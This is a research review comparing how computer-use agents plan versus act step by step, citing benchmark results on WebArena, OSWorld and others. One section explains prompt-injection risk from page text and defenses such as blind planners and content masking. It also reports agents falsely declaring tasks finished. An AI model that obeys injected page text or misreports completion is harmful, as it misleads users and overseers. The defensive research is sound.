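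The last stage repairs programs that break. If a piece of Python code crashes, a model rewrites it. If a click keeps failing, a vision-based agent examines the screenshot and the DOM, finds the control again and corrects the map for future tasks. The rest of the program stays the same. Zhong and colleagues report that about 20% to 30% of runs needed repairs when GPT-4o wrote the programs, but generally none were needed when Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, wrote them. A complete redesign of a site may require a new crawl.

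### Counting comments with more downvotes than upvotes

In one group of WebArena tasks, the agent has to find whoever made the latest post in a forum, such as Showerthoughts, and count that person's comments that have more downvotes than upvotes. ActionEngine divides the work as follows, with the code simplified:

| Part of the task | What the model writes in advance | What code does during the run |
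|---|---|---|
| Open the forum | `open_forum("Showerthoughts")` | Follows the linked path and clicks through to the forum |
| Find the author | `author = latest_post().author` | Reads the username from the page and stores it |
| Collect the comments | `comments = all_comments(author)` | Goes to the author's comments and reads them with their votes |
| Select the right ones | `c.downvotes > c.upvotes` | Applies the comparison to every comment |
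| Count them | `len(selected)` | Counts the items in the list |

The model writes the comparison once, before it has seen any comments, and Python applies it the same way however many comments there are. A step-by-step agent has to keep track of the author's name, the voting rule and the running total while it moves between pages.

The program can still return the wrong number. If the model reverses the comparison, every comment goes into the wrong group. If the map's rule for reading comments misses some of them, Python will correctly count an incomplete list. The model also has to interpret "latest post" correctly before the program counts anything.

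ActionEngine completed all five tasks of this type, with one model call and an average of 65 seconds each. AgentOccam, a step-by-step web agent, completed three of the five and averaged 17.8 calls and 343 seconds. This comparison favored ActionEngine, because it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 while AgentOccam used the older GPT-4 Turbo. Across the experiment's 106 forum tasks, ActionEngine succeeded on 95% and AgentOccam on 66%.

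### What the WebArena results depend on

A larger comparison by Zhong and colleagues removed this problem by running every agent on the same model. It covered 655 WebArena tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionEngine | 91.2% | 27 seconds | $0.05 |
| Claude Code | 82.7% | 87 seconds | $0.40 |
| AgentOccam | 56.8% | 787 seconds | $0.34 |

ActionEngine completed about 56 more tasks than Claude Code, a difference too large to be explained by chance. It was also about three times as fast and cost an eighth as much per task. These costs exclude the crawl, which took 36 to 260 minutes and $11.60 to $37.20 per site. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the crawl pays for itself after 39 to 101 tasks, which a company processing orders on the same site every day would soon reach but someone booking a single appointment would not.

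ActionEngine's success rate depends heavily on the quality of its map. With the map from the crawl alone, it scored 73.1%, below Claude Code's 82.7%. It reached 91.2% only after Zhong and colleagues refined the map in a warm-up that used WebArena's own task templates. A template is a task with blanks for details such as a forum's name, so the warm-up exposed the system to the kinds of task it would later face in the test.

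That makes 91.2% a reasonable estimate for a business that repeats a known set of jobs and can correct its map as it goes. For an unfamiliar job on a newly crawled site, 73.1% is probably closer. The results with the two maps differ by 18.1 points, about twice ActionEngine's lead over Claude Code. Zhong and colleagues found no failures caused by map errors after the warm-up. Moving the control logic into code therefore doesn't guarantee better results than a good step-by-step agent, because the code also needs accurate information about the site.

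Zhong and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and attributed about 23 of them to ambiguous tasks. One request was to "thumbs down the top 2 posts ever in history". ActionEngine looked for the top posts on the whole site, but the request referred to a forum named "history". In another task, five pairs of yoga pants had arrived, but it was unclear whether to add five to the stock or set the stock to five. Some of ActionEngine's answers are defensible, but manual review leaves room for generous judgments, especially when researchers assess their own system.

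About 22 other failures involved searches whose results the model couldn't predict when it wrote the program. When asked to list open issues about the "OPT model", ActionEngine searched for those exact words and found nothing, because the issues had titles such as "OPT-175B inference". A person would have tried a different search. These failures also suggest that Piet and colleagues were too optimistic when they found no WebArena task that required replanning. They assumed complete programming interfaces, which remove much of the difficulty of using a site's real search box. The same difficulty affects any plan that a model writes without seeing the screen.

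Zhong and colleagues turned off the repair stage for this test. With repairs on, ActionEngine could look at the results and try other keywords, but it would then work much like a step-by-step agent. Fixing all 22 search failures would raise its success rate by only about 3 percentage points.

The ActionEngine evaluation also ran each task just once, so the results don't show whether the system is consistent. A program's instructions stay the same once it is written, but if the model writes a new program for the same request, that program may be different. Calls to a model during the run can also return different answers. Measuring pass^k would require several complete runs, with the model writing a new program each time.

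### Letting the agent rewrite its program

A less rigid approach is to let the model write a short program, look at the result and change the program if necessary. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) gives the model a terminal to type commands and write Playwright scripts. The model can open a browser, fill in a whole form with one script, take a screenshot when it needs one, and read the error message if something breaks. It doesn't need a crawl or map of the site.

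Webwright only partly moves control into code, because the model still decides what to do after each script. The model can therefore try new keywords after a failed search, which ActionEngine couldn't do with its repair stage off. Code keeps track of progress through loops inside a script, but the model has to do so between scripts.

Lu and colleagues found that the model often declared a task finished too early. They now require it to run its final script again in a fresh folder, save logs and screenshots, and judge whether the result meets the request. If the model decides it doesn't, the harness rejects the claim that the task is finished and the model continues. The rerun can expose a script that worked only because of something left over from an earlier attempt. The judgment is less independent because the model is assessing its own work.

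Webwright scored 86.7% with GPT-5.4 and 84.7% with Claude Opus 4.7 on Online-Mind2Web, where an AI judge grades agents on 300 tasks on live websites. It also did well on Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks that often involve several sites. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that extends the approach to desktop software. The table compares the two systems with screenshot-based agents, all running on GPT-5.4.

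| How GPT-5.4 works | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and clicks | 83.4% | 33.5% |
| Webwright | 86.7% | 60.1% |
| CUAWright | 88.1% | 77.5% |

The gains are small on Online-Mind2Web and very large on Odysseys, which is consistent with the argument about long tasks. On the hardest Odysseys tasks, the success rate rose from 3.7% with screenshots to 69.7% with CUAWright. But on the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, Webwright scored 76.6%, the same as the screenshot baseline reported in *CUAWright*. Both code-writing systems can also read the page's structure as text, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gain comes from better control.

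The benefit on desktop tasks depends on the model. On OSWorld 2.0, CUAWright raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 fully completed from 13.9% to 25.7%. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the share hardly changed (27.3% to 27.6%), although partial credit rose from 62.7% to 67.9%. The cost fell from $13.90 to about $4.40 per task. Lu and colleagues left out three of the 108 tasks for technical reasons, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

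In another test, telling GPT-5.6 Sol not to create or change files directly through the terminal lowered partial credit by about 12 points and the completion rate from 27.6% to 15.5%. The agent could still click through the programs and issue other commands, so direct access to files accounts for much of CUAWright's performance. Such access is also risky, because a script can damage many files before anyone sees a warning and CUAWright cannot automatically undo the changes.

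GPT-5.6 Sol used at least some simulated clicks or keystrokes in 75 of the 105 desktop tasks, so code entirely replaced the mouse and keyboard in only a minority of them. The agent fully completed 25% of those 75 tasks and 33% of the tasks it handled through the terminal alone. The terminal-only tasks may simply have been easier, since the agent chose how to approach each task.

Supporters of this approach also hope that agents will build up a library of reliable scripts. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol saved 776 scripts or similar files but ran only about a quarter of them more than once within the same task. Reuse across tasks could be more valuable, but someone would have to check that old scripts still work. *Webwright* warns that a saved script can fail silently after a site changes, and predicts that agents will keep using ordinary clicks on pages that are new, unstable or inaccessible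 to code.

This flexibility is also expensive. Webwright with GPT-5.4 averaged 26.3 steps and $2.37 per task on Online-Mind2Web, compared with $0.05 for ActionEngine on WebArena. The models and tasks differ, but an agent that must explore a site and debug its script will usually cost more than one that already has a map of the site.

### Bundling common steps into one action

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) leaves the overall task to a step-by-step agent and uses code for short, familiar routines. For a drop-down list, for example, code clicks the list and collects the options that appear, the model picks one by number, and code clicks that option. For a form, the model chooses the fields and their values, code fills them in, and the model reviews the completed form before submitting it.

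These routines break one difficult decision into several easier ones, and code keeps track of their order. They don't necessarily reduce the number of model calls, but the agent doesn't have to examine the whole page again each time a menu opens or a field changes. The agent returns to its normal loop when the routine ends, so it can still choose a different next step if the next page is unexpected.

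WebChallenger used GLM-4-32B, a fairly small model with publicly available weights, along with a smaller vision model. It scored 56.3% on WebArena and 51.0% on Online-Mind2Web, where people graded its results. It scored 48.7% on VisualWebArena, which requires agents to interpret images, and 70.9% on WorkArena, a set of tasks in business software. These scores are well below those of the best current agents but high for models of this size.

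Hwang and colleagues tested the value of bundling by removing it and keeping the rest of the system. On 165 WebArena tasks, the success rate fell from 58.8% to 49.1%. The largest drop, from 60% to 40%, was in the shop administration system, which has many forms and filters. On the map site, which has a single simple interface, success rose from 45.1% to 48.4%, a difference of only one task out of 31.

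Bundling also reduced the average number of steps from 9.85 to 7.20, though part of this reduction comes from counting a whole routine as one step. The number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, fell by 28%, which is a better measure of the work saved.

Other parts of WebChallenger made a similar or larger difference. The success rate fell by 7.6 points when Hwang and colleagues removed the stored knowledge of each site, and by 17.6 points when they removed the system that selects the relevant parts of a page and gave the model the full page text.

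## Writing the whole plan before the agent looks at the screen

WebChallenger's model still reads each page before deciding what to do next. Some security researchers think the model in charge shouldn't see the page at all, so they have it write a complete plan from the user's request alone. They call this single-shot planning. Their main aim is safety, but their experiments are also the strictest test of fixed plans, because the planner has to prepare for a screen it never sees.

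### Why the planner is blind

A product page may contain text from the shop, a seller, several customers and an advertiser. A step-by-step agent reads all of it along with the user's request and may mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. Piet and colleagues note that the agent reads this text just before it chooses its next action, often while logged in to the user's account.

Training and filters make such mistakes rarer but don't rule them out. A stricter remedy is the dual-LLM pattern, which uses two language models (LLMs). A planner writes the program and never sees the page. A perception model reads the page, but only to answer the program's questions. Text on the page then can't add new instructions, because the program already contains every action the agent could take. False content on the page can still affect which branch of the program runs.

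*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, one implementation of this pattern, as losing comparatively little usefulness on AgentDojo. In that benchmark, agents call functions with fixed meanings, such as one that sends an email. Clicks are much harder to plan. Piet and colleagues point out that a click at the same coordinates can open a product, buy it or delete it, depending on the page. The target of the next click may also not exist until the agent has made the previous one.

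### Observe, verify, act

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to graphical interfaces with a planning method called NOVA. The planner receives the user's request, a list of functions and general advice about using a computer. Unlike ActionEngine, it has no map of the site. It writes a program in a language similar to Python, and an interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from the screen, the interpreter queries the perception model and stores the answer in a variable. Later lines can use the variable, but the planner never receives its contents.

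The advice tells the planner to build the program from three operations:

- **Observe.** The perception model summarizes the screenshot, or a function lists the page's text and controls.
- **Verify.** A function called `verify_hypothesis` compares this description with a statement the planner wrote in advance, such as "we are on the login page". It works as a yes-or-no check, though it can also return "unknown". The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch.
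- **Act.** The perception model finds the target's coordinates, and the interpreter clicks or types. It then compares the screen before and after. If nothing has changed, the program can try another way.

Before the agent clicks a target, another model compares the perception model's reasoning with the request and rejects the coordinates if the two don't match. The check is there because models trained to operate computers sometimes return the location of whatever they would click next instead of the target they were asked to find.

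A cookie banner shows how the parts fit together. The planner can't know whether a site will display one, or what its button will say, so it writes code for each possibility. This is a simplified version of the code in NOVA's plans:

```
page = get_page_elements()
banner = verify_hypothesis(page, "A cookie notice is visible")

if banner == "OK":
    accepted = False
    for wording in ["Accept all", "I agree", "Dismiss"]:
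        if not accepted:
            button = find(wording)                      # screenshot
            if button is None:
                button = find_element_by_text(wording)  # page text
            if button is not None:
                accepted = (click(button) != "FAIL")

# The rest of the plan continues here
```

If there is no banner, the check fails and the program skips the block. If there is a banner with a button labeled "I agree", the first search may find nothing, but the second finds the button and the program clicks it. In both cases the agent continues with the same next line. But if the button says "Continue without accepting" and neither search matches it, the banner stays open, and the planner can't look at the screen to come up with another wording.

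### How long the plans become

In an example plan for the request "Browse the natural products database", the cookie code appears three times: for the opening page, the search results and the database itself. The plan also has separate branches for a browser that is already on a website, a browser on an empty tab, and a desktop with no browser open. Foerster and colleagues compared the average size of such plans with plans for AgentDojo and with plans from a simpler version of their own system:

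| Type of plan | Lines of code | Function calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CaMeL on OSWorld, generic prompt | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| CaMeL on OSWorld, with NOVA | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

NOVA's plans have almost one branch for every function call. Roughly half of the calls are fallbacks that don't run on any given attempt.

Even a plan this long can miss the right route. In the example task, the browser is already open on drugs.com, and the user wants a page on that site. To reach it, the agent must open the section on drugs and medications, then find "Natural Products" among the drug categories. Planners tended to leave the site and search for scientific databases they had learned about in training. Foerster and colleagues had to add strong advice to explore the open site first.

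Other tasks are impossible to plan without first looking at the screen. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to read their email and complete all the action items in it. The planner can't write those actions before the agent has read the messages.

### What the structure adds on OSWorld

Foerster and colleagues first tested NOVA on 60 OSWorld tasks, using UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small ByteDance model, to read the screen. Within three attempts, NOVA's plans completed 35 tasks, while plans written with a generic prompt and no verify function completed 11. On the first attempt alone, the counts were 25 and 4.

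These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Without the checks, one wrong assumption usually ruined every later step, and the simpler plans succeeded only on short jobs such as changing a font size. But the generic prompt also lacked NOVA's advice on cookie banners, searching and navigation, so the checks don't account for the whole difference. The researchers developed their method by studying which plans succeeded on OSWorld, so NOVA probably does better on this benchmark than it would on unfamiliar software.

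The appendix shows that the 60 tasks are the ones UI-TARS had completed in a single attempt without a plan, using at most 15 steps. Selecting tasks this way gives the unplanned agent a score of 60 out of 60. NOVA completed 25 of the 60 tasks on its first attempt and 35 within three attempts.

They chose the tasks for the larger models the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 tasks without a plan. With NOVA, it completed only 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. The paper's claim that NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models comes from the five-attempt result.

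That 28% probably understates how well planning works by a little, since Claude wouldn't have completed all 109 tasks again on a repeat run without a plan. The set also leaves out tasks that Claude failed without a plan but might have completed with one. Still, a user who runs a task once should expect something closer to 28% than to 57%.

The choice of tasks also affects what can be concluded about perception. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, the researchers replaced the perception model with the larger OpenCUA-32B and then with Claude. The number of tasks completed within five attempts rose only from 39 to 40 with OpenCUA-32B and 41 with Claude. They conclude that the planner matters much more than the model that reads the screen. But UI-TARS had already read the screen well enough to complete all of these tasks, so a better perception model had little room to improve the results.

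### Testing the claimed 19% improvement

The paper also reports that NOVA improves the performance of small models by up to 19%. This figure comes from the full OSWorld benchmark, where NOVA with UI-TARS scored 29.0% and UI-TARS alone scored 24.4%. The difference is 4.6 percentage points, or 19% of the lower score.

However, NOVA had three attempts at each task and UI-TARS alone had one. Foerster and colleagues also report NOVA's first-attempt result, but only for the 339 tasks that a script could grade. The other 30 tasks count as successes by default in both headline scores. Adding them to NOVA's first-attempt result gives a fair comparison:

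| Agent | Attempts | Graded tasks completed | Including 30 default successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS without a plan | 1 | 60 of 339 | 90 of 369 (24.4%) |
| UI-TARS with NOVA | 1 | 51 of 339 | 81 of 369 (22.0%) |
| UI-TARS with NOVA | 3 | 77 of 339 | 107 of 369 (29.0%) |

With only one attempt at each task, the improvement disappeared, and the planned agent completed nine fewer tasks. That gap is small enough to be chance, so the plan may not have made UI-TARS worse.

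Even this comparison favors planning in one respect, because NOVA's planner was GPT-5, a much stronger model than UI-TARS. GPT-5's knowledge very likely helped, so planning before seeing the screen probably hurt performance by about as much.

NOVA completes more tasks when given more attempts because the planner writes a different program each time. On average, two plans for the same task shared only about 4% of their possible paths. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 3 tasks on the first attempt and 12 within five attempts. Gemini 3 Pro completed 5 on the first attempt but only 6 within five, because its plans were all very similar.

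This variety doesn't help much with a task such as booking a flight, because the user can't safely let the agent make five bookings and keep the correct one.

### Stronger models lose more from planning blind

A later study gave both kinds of agent the same number of attempts. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, present COBRA, which also writes a branching plan in advance and adds limits on what each branch may do. They tested it on 361 OSWorld tasks, with up to five attempts per task for every agent:

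| Model that operates the computer | Step by step | With a blind plan | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 36.8% | GPT-5 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 23.8% | 32.4% | GPT-5 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | 33.2% | GPT-5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% | Kimi K2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% | Claude Sonnet 5 |

The small models did better when GPT-5 planned for them, but the gain shrank as the model operating the computer became stronger. When the same model wrote the plan and operated the computer, it completed far fewer tasks than it did without a plan. The last two rows are a better test of planning itself because the plan doesn't come from a more capable model. Anyone who can afford to run Claude Sonnet 5 at every step would do better to let it look at the screen as it works than to have it follow a plan written beforehand.

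The effect varied by application. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 74% to 30% on spreadsheet tasks, but rose from 35% to 62% in the image editor GIMP and from 61% to 78% in the code editor VS Code. Perhaps the menus and commands in those editors are easier to predict than the contents of a spreadsheet. COBRA could also call some functions directly instead of clicking, which may have helped.

Zingrillo and colleagues also report that COBRA completed 36 of the 86 tasks that the two studies share, compared with 22 for NOVA. NOVA's 22 matches its published total for those applications after three attempts, while COBRA had up to five, so some of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

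### Merging five plans into one

Different plans succeed on different tasks, so COBRA can combine several before it starts. Without seeing the screen, the planner writes five programs from the same request, each with a different strategy. For example, one follows the usual menus, while another checks that the task is possible before acting. A final call, also without access to the screen, merges them into one program that keeps the alternative routes as branches.

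When GPT-5 planned for UI-TARS, merging raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361 (21.6% to 29.1%). The 105 included all 78 earlier successes and 27 of the 55 tasks that ordinary plans had completed only on the second to fifth attempt.

Some of those 27 would probably have succeeded with any fresh plan, because ordinary planning already sometimes worked on them. The merged plans also still completed all of the 78 tasks, which is better evidence because a fresh set of ordinary plans would almost certainly have failed on a few. Merging therefore seems to make a single run more dependable, though five separate attempts still completed more tasks (133).

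Merged planning also cost more, at $0.59 and about 150,000 planner tokens per task, compared with $0.33 and 73,000 tokens for ordinary planning with retries.

### Committing to one action at a time

Calling the planner more often does little to make up for its inability to anticipate the screen if it gets almost no new information between calls. Foerster and colleagues tested this by combining NOVA with Fides, a system in which the planner writes one line at a time. The planner could read the answers to its yes-or-no checks but still couldn't see the page. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, the combined system completed 20 on the first attempt and 40 within five, about the same as NOVA's 25 and 39. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unplanned agent, compared with 1.88 times for NOVA.

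*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner see part of the page. It puts labeled blocks over everything that outsiders could have written, such as reviews and advertisements, and leaves the site's own buttons, menus and field names visible. At each step, the planner looks at this partly covered page and writes a short program that produces one action.

Suppose a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The planner sees the form and a block labeled as a review. It writes a program that requests the text in that block and types it into Description. A separate model reads the review, and a third model finds the field on the covered screenshot. The system inserts the text only after locating the field. The planner never reads the review, but it sees the updated form before writing the next program, so it can respond if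 a dialog has opened.

Choudhary and colleagues tested this on 400 WebArena tasks, using three recent models and five runs per task. Secure-CUA succeeded on 53.55% of runs, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected step-by-step agent. A version of the whole-task planner built by Foerster and colleagues succeeded on 13.17%. That planner always used GPT-5, while Secure-CUA planned with newer models, so the comparison exaggerates the value of seeing the page, though the difference in models alone is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

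A separate team found a similar gap with the same model planning in every system. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested a whole-task planner against their own design, SA-CUA, whose planner sees only the trusted parts of the screen and chooses each action in turn. They used 36 OSWorld tasks and 99 tasks on purpose-built websites:

| Tasks and model | Whole plan, blind | Step by step, trusted parts visible | Step by step, everything visible |
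|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, average of three models (Choudhary and colleagues) | 13.2% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| OSWorld, Qwen3.8-27B (Seip and colleagues) | 8.3% | 30.6% | 58.3% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6-Luna (Seip and colleagues) | 8.3% | 38.9% | 58.3% |
| Purpose-built sites, Qwen3.8-27B (Seip and colleagues) | 9.1% | 50.5% | 90.9% |
| Purpose-built sites, GPT-5.6-Luna (Seip and colleagues) | 19.2% | 49.5% | 91.9% |

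Seip and colleagues used their own system prompt for the blind planner. Since NOVA's results depended heavily on its prompt, a better prompt might have raised these scores. But they would have had to be several times higher to match those of the agents that could see the screen.

SA-CUA loses more usefulness than Secure-CUA partly because it hides more. It starts with the whole screen covered and reveals only what its rules classify as safe. In a test on 160 hand-labeled screens, rules written by GPT-5.6-Luna left about 62% of the trusted items covered. SA-CUA also does not act on information from outsiders unless it can confirm that information elsewhere, which makes some tasks impossible.

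Secure-CUA's effect also varied between models, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 20.4 points higher with Secure-CUA than without it on the shop administration site, possibly because the planner had less clutter to read. Claude Opus 5 scored 13.4 points lower with Secure-CUA on one site. Secure-CUA used about 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took roughly three times as long, averaging seven minutes per task.

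A simpler design keeps the ordinary step-by-step loop and covers only the untrusted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent ask a separate model about the covered parts, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built websites, three models completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks cost less, because the agents had less to read and used filters instead of scrolling through long lists.

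Someone still has to mark which parts of each site are trusted. Nikolić and colleagues did this by hand for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, and needed 15 to 30 rules per site. Choudhary and colleagues also wrote their rules by hand.

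## The view that agents should keep deciding as the page changes

Secure-CUA's planner, which saw only part of the page, completed about four times as many tasks as a planner that saw none of it. Supporters of step-by-step agents think this result generalizes, because much of what an agent needs to know appears only while it works. They therefore want the agent to choose each action based on the latest screen, and they focus on checking the results.

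### What a plan can't know in advance

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, write the choice that a step-by-step agent makes as

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, I)

Here I is the user's instruction, and hₜ is the record of every screen and action up to step t. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, and the agent samples its next action from those probabilities. A blind plan chooses all its actions from I alone. A step-by-step agent could ignore the screen and follow any such plan, so the best possible step-by-step agent does at least as well as the best possible plan.

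Real models are far from optimal, so the argument from information holds only to the extent that the agent can use what it sees.

Notifications, dialogs and changes in window focus often alter the screen while an agent works, but the OSWorld benchmark normally leaves these out. *ENVS* (2026) describes a version with interruptions, in which a simulated second user opens and uses other programs while the agent works. This user never touches the files that count toward the task, and an agent can recover from each interruption in a few ordinary actions. A script that doesn't check the screen will type into the unexpected window, which a step-by-step agent will see in its next screenshot.

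An agent that takes one screenshot after each action may still miss important screen states. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) presents tasks in which such states come and go between screenshots.

Search results are even harder to plan for than interruptions, as ActionEngine's failed search for the "OPT model" showed. A fixed plan also carries early mistakes forward. If its third step opens the wrong customer's record, the remaining steps may all work and change the wrong customer's address. An agent that reads the name at the top of the page might notice the mistake and stop.

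### Taking the planner out of Agent S3

Agent S2 used a manager to divide the task into subgoals and a worker to choose the clicks and keystrokes to reach them. In its successor, Agent S3, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the manager and let the worker revise its approach at any step. They argue that current models can keep track of a short plan without help, and that a separate planner can do harm when its subgoals become outdated.

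The worker can also call a coding agent for jobs such as editing hundreds of spreadsheet cells. The coding agent returns a checklist and a summary of what it did, and the worker inspects the result on screen before continuing. All three versions in the table ran on GPT-5.

| Version | Success on OSWorld | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, with manager | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39 minutes |
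| Agent S2, without manager | 57.9% | 41.4 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3, without manager and with coding agent | 62.6% | 35.1 | 15 minutes |

Removing the manager gained 9.1 points, or about 33 of the 361 tasks, and halved the time. This is good evidence against adding a separate planner to a capable model, but weaker evidence against fixed plans, because Agent S2's worker already looked at the screen before each click. The last 4.7 points came with the coding agent, so part of Agent S3's success supports doing more of the work in code, although Agent S3 decides during the task when to use that agent.

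### Choosing among several runs

A single run of Agent S3 is still unreliable, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues run the agent several times on separate copies of the machine and keep one result. Their selection method, Behavior Judge, records what changed between the screenshots taken before and after each action. For clicks, it marks the pointer's position and enlarges the area around it, since an agent may continue as if it had pressed Save when it missed. A model then compares the records of all the runs and picks the best run.

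With ten GPT-5 runs per task, this raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. Five GPT-5 runs combined with five Claude Opus 4.5 runs reached 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.36%. Single runs by newer models now score higher, but the method doesn't depend on any particular model.

The judge matters only when some runs succeed and others fail. With GPT-5, this happened on 159 tasks, and the judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of them. The published averages imply that a random pick would have succeeded about 62% of the time. The judge's real accuracy is probably higher than measured, because OSWorld's scripts accept only one solution to some tasks. After people checked the apparent mistakes, the measured accuracy rose to 92.8%.

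Some of the remaining mistakes were visual. In one task, a user wanted more vibrant colors in a photo. The run set vibrancy to −17.0, but the model that described it missed the minus sign and reported an increase. The judge also sometimes chose a run with a long, plausible series of clicks over one in which the coding agent finished the job in a single step.

Ten runs at $0.72 each cost $7.20 per task, not including the cost of judging them. They also need ten copies of the starting state, which is easy to arrange for a document on a virtual machine. Separate machines don't help if all ten agents use the same email account or shopping cart.

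### A plan as a reminder

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, compared the two approaches more directly. They ran WebArena's standard step-by-step agent and a version that writes a numbered plan first, both on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The planning agent sees the opening page before it writes the plan. At every step, it receives the plan again with the text of the current page and chooses its next action. The plan therefore serves more as a reminder than as a program, and the agent is free to depart from it.

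Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 of the 812 WebArena tasks themselves and recorded every step, so that they could judge the steps agents took as well as the outcomes. They used a language model to compare the agents' steps with their own.

| Measure | Step by step | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success, as reported | 38.41% | 36.29% |
| Human steps that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
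| Element accuracy | 82% | 89% |
| Departures from the human route that the agent recovered from | 36% | 31% |
| Average number of steps (people took 7.9) | 15.0 | 20.2 |

The planning agent did worse on most measures but better on element accuracy. Despite its name, element accuracy compares the action the agent announced with the action it then performed, rather than checking whether it chose the right element. An agent can therefore announce the wrong action, carry it out and lose no points. It does lose points if it announces a scroll but writes `scroll [direction=down]` where the harness accepts only `scroll [down]`.

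One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The person doing the task noticed that the map wasn't set to walking directions and selected "Foot". The plan had no such step because its writer had not yet seen the directions form. An agent could execute every line of that plan correctly and still report the wrong time for the walk.

Comparing an agent's steps with the human route also unfairly penalizes an agent that finds another valid way to do the task. But even on the tasks it completed, the planning agent matched only 63% of the human steps, against 89% for the step-by-step agent, and it needed a third more steps overall.

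The overall success rates are a bigger problem because they are higher than the rate for any single site, which is impossible for an average. Neither agent succeeded on more than 13% of the tasks on any site. The five site rates add up to 39.4% for the step-by-step agent and 38.3% for the planning agent, so the reported totals look more like sums than averages. If so, both agents completed about 8% of the tasks. Even if the reported totals are correct, the 2.1-point gap between them is small enough to be chance. Shahnovsky and Dror recommend planning ahead for shops, where they say the planning agent did better, but their table gives it 2.5% on the shop and the step-by-step agent 5.0%. The experiment shows what a plan leaves out, but it provides very little evidence about which agent completes more tasks.

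### Changing the website under the agent

None of these tests shows whether step-by-step agents adapt when a page does something unexpected. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BreakingWeb, a benchmark built to test this. It has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, including versions of Gmail, Amazon and Booking. An agent attempts each task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers have changed it. The instruction, starting data and definition of success stay the same.

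The changes imitate ordinary trouble on the web, and they enter at four points:

- **The content.** A phishing email sits in the inbox, or a decoy record resembles the right one.
- **The server's data.** Timestamps are out of order, or a label is missing.
- **The network.** A request fails with a temporary error, or the server appears to confirm a change that it never made.
- **The page in the browser.** An overlay covers a button, or the page ignores a click.

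Each change has to be detectable, and a competent user has to be able to work around it with a few extra actions. Yin and colleagues grade the agent on the site's stored data, regardless of what the screen showed. If the task is to mark five unread invoices as read, the agent must mark all five and leave every other message unchanged.

They tested six text-reading agents, which received the page's DOM as text, with a limit of 40 actions:

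| Model | Success on the normal site | Success on the changed site | Failure rate among runs declared finished on the changed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

The changes lowered the success rate by 22.9 points on average. Stronger agents weren't protected. The best one's rate dropped the most, though it also started highest and so had the furthest to fall. On the changed site, agents failed 49.4% of the tasks they had completed on the normal site. They might have failed some of those on a second normal run too, so the 22.9-point drop is a more reliable measure of the changes' effect.

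The agents' success rate fell by about 10 points when the trouble mainly required them to wait or retry. It fell by about 33 points when they had to back out of a blocked route, and by about the same amount when they had to check that an action had worked.

People handled the changes much better than the agents did. Yin and colleagues had human participants do 140 of the tasks in both versions. On the first attempt, their success rate was 76.4% on the original version and 66.4% on the changed one, a loss of 10.0 points. When they repeated each task immediately after a reset, the rates were 80.7% and 75.0%, a loss of 5.7 points. Yin and colleagues emphasize the second comparison, in which the agents' losses are three to five times as large. But by then the participants had met the obstacle once, while the agents started fresh every time. The agents lost a little over twice as much as people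 did on their first attempt.

Even so, people failed a third of the changed tasks on their first attempt, so the changes were not trivial. A benchmark full of obstacles also doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### Declaring the task finished

The most damaging change was a false confirmation. The server replies as if the save had succeeded, and the page may display "Saved", but the stored data stays the same. The six agents failed 70% of the 504 runs that included this kind of change.

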